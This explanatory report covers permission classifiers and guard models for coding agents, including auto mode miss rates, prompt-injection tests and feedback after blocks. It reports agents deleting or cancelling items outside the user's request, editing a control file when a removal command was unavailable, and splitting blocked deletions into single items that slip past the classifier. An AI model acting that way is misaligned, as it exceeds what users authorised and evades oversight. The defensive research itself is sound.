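In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result for auto mode. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests named the target, while others left the agent to work out which items the user meant. Items it was not supposed to touch had names similar to those of the targets. The table compares the results with those from Anthropic's own tests.

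| Unsafe actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Actions outside an ambiguous request, classifier consulted | 91 | 70% |
| All actions outside an ambiguous request | 142 | 81% |

The rates come from different versions of auto mode and different tests, but one large difference is how much of the danger is visible in the call. Sending a password to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the user wanted, while cancelling a job looks the same whether it belongs to the user or a colleague.

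Another part of the gap comes from actions that never reached the classifier. More than a third of the 253 changes the agents attempted were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command for removing stored files was unavailable, the agent edited the file that listed them instead. Anthropic exempts edits because developers can review them later, but later review works less well for a file that controls a live system than for program code.

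Auto mode also raised more false alarms in the stress test, wrongly blocking 19.8 per cent of the authorised changes, compared with 0.4 per cent of calls in ordinary traffic. Overall, it raised the share of requests that the agent completed safely only from 29.7 to 32.8 per cent. Ji and colleagues stress that their benchmark deliberately targets the boundary of what the user allowed, so its rates don't apply to everyday work.

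Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found another reason for the high miss rates. They ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, whose checkers missed 54, 93 and 80 per cent of out-of-scope actions. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so.

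Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state its scope, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. They had the checkers judge the recorded actions again, with and without the sentence.

| Harness | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
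| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell here, although a designer usually has to accept more of one to reduce the other. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A user's own description would have gaps and would probably help less.

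The 81 per cent miss rate therefore reflects missing information as much as bad judgment. The missing information does not fully justify the misses, because auto mode is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include a nearly identical case, in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name.

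Using a stronger model did not fix the checkers' errors. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with GPT-5.6 Luna and 82 with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. In another benchmark, the same refusals raised false alarms from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

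Using a common procedure with nine models, Yang and colleagues found that adding tool results to the original requests reduced the miss rate only when the scope was stated. The rate went from 58 to 62 per cent without a stated scope, and fell from 9 to 2 per cent with one. A rule that the agent may cancel only the user's own jobs is hard to apply if the owner's name appears only in a tool result that the checker never receives.

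Hiding tool results from the classifier protects it from instructions planted in them but can remove facts it needs. A good compromise is for trusted software to look up those facts and give the classifier only those. Auto mode has moved in this direction. It now checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code, and it shows the classifier the current state of the project before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work.

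A model judge may correctly find that an action is poorly authorised and still approve it. Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. A fixed rule that blocked every poorly authorised action would have stopped all 76. Designers can therefore use a model to judge authorisation and ordinary software to make the final decision.

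### Guard models under attack

When an attacker is involved, the check has to separate the user's wishes from instructions the agent found while working. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The benefit of a check is easier to measure in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review cut the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

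Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted dangerous actions into records of real programming sessions to find ones that auto mode would miss. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

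Auto mode uses a general model with long instructions. A company can also train a small guard model only to judge the next step. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model with 4 billion parameters. Its training examples include pairs of runs that are identical until one agent takes an unsafe action and the other a safe one, so the guard has to judge the action and can't learn to distrust the whole situation. Other examples use the same tools for harmless purposes.

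Many existing guards make far more errors of one kind than the other. In one comparison, a guard called AgentDoG caught 98.8 per cent of unsafe actions but allowed only 26.5 per cent of safe ones. An ordinary small model caught only 22.2 per cent of unsafe actions but allowed 98.9 per cent of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues correct for this during training by giving more weight to whichever kind of action the guard is currently judging less accurately. The trained guard caught 86.4 per cent of unsafe actions and allowed 78.4 per cent of safe ones.

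On two benchmarks of prompt injection, StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3 per cent, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 points. Much of this was due to balanced training, which raised task completion from 85.3 to 90.7 per cent on one benchmark and from 60.0 to 66.7 per cent on the other, compared with standard training, and let through only 0.3 points more attacks on each. The trade-off was much worse on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, where the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4 but the completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent. No guard in the study did well on both measures. The tests didn't include attackers who adapted to the guard.

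### What the agent does after a block

False alarms matter more in long runs. If each safe call has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of a wrong block, the chance of at least one in 200 calls is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55 per cent. If a false alarm ended the run, more than half of such runs would fail for no good reason. In auto mode, the agent instead receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the restriction. A false alarm then usually costs one more attempt.

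If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks may well be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block about 8 of them along with 40 safe calls, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. An agent or user who sees mostly mistaken blocks has some reason to treat any block as an obstacle, even a correct one.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, tested whether feedback is better than stopping the run. Their guard model, TS-Guard, judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the next call is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe. The agent receives this assessment and tries again. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent, the results were as follows:

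| Response to an unsafe call | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return feedback to the agent | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Giving the agent feedback prevented nearly as many attacks as stopping the run, and let the agent finish about twice as many tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the version that stopped the run also had a separate input filter. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models follow injected instructions less often.

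The content of the feedback also matters. In another test with a smaller agent, 86.5 per cent of attacks succeeded without a guard, compared with 26.0 per cent when the agent received only a safety rating and 7.0 per cent when it received the full assessment. The full assessment also raised the share of tasks completed from 52.5 to 58.1 per cent. Soteria goes further by showing the agent a permitted next step after each block.

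An agent that is allowed to continue after a block may try something equally harmful that the check misses. Auto mode limits this risk by handing control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or by ending the run if no user is available. Suppose an agent keeps proposing dangerous actions and the classifier misses each with an independent probability of 17 per cent. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent. The real figure is probably lower if the attempts are similar, since the classifier will tend to classify them the same way. For irreversible actions, a designer may still prefer to stop at the first block.

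An agent can also get around a block unintentionally. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed a larger share of unauthorised actions when the request named one target than when it covered many, although this was partly because the mix of tasks differed. They also saw agents retry blocked commands one item at a time. Splitting a large deletion into single-item deletions may therefore make it more likely to get past the classifier.

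### Delay, cost and the use of people's time

A fixed rule takes milliseconds, but a guard model has to process the conversation before answering. Anthropic's auto mode reduces this delay by first asking the classifier for a one-word answer. Of 200 safe calls that reach the classifier, the first stage clears about 183, and only the other 17 need slower reasoning. The second stage can also reuse most of the first stage's processing because their inputs are almost identical. At launch, Anthropic warned of a small effect on cost and delay, and in August it stopped charging most subscribers for the extra text.

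Another design runs the command first, in a way the harness can reverse. The test harness in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back a blocked command and returns the reason to the agent. Like SafeHarness's recovery layer, this approach cannot undo a sent email.

Waiting for a person is usually the longest delay, especially overnight. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, one engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three finished proposals in the morning. With manual approval, the agent might have stopped at its first command.

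These companies still use fixed rules and people where a mistake would be serious. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic has added categories of action that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic's prohibitions are fixed, but a model still has to recognise when an action falls under one.

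People may also pay more attention to approval requests that cover more and come less often. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents. This suggests that users read the plans, but not that they are good at finding dangerous ones, since many of the rejections probably concern quality or taste. The office agent could therefore read files and draft its report without interrupting the employee, then ask for approval once. The request would show the partner's address, the finished text and a note that some of the text came from the customer spreadsheet.
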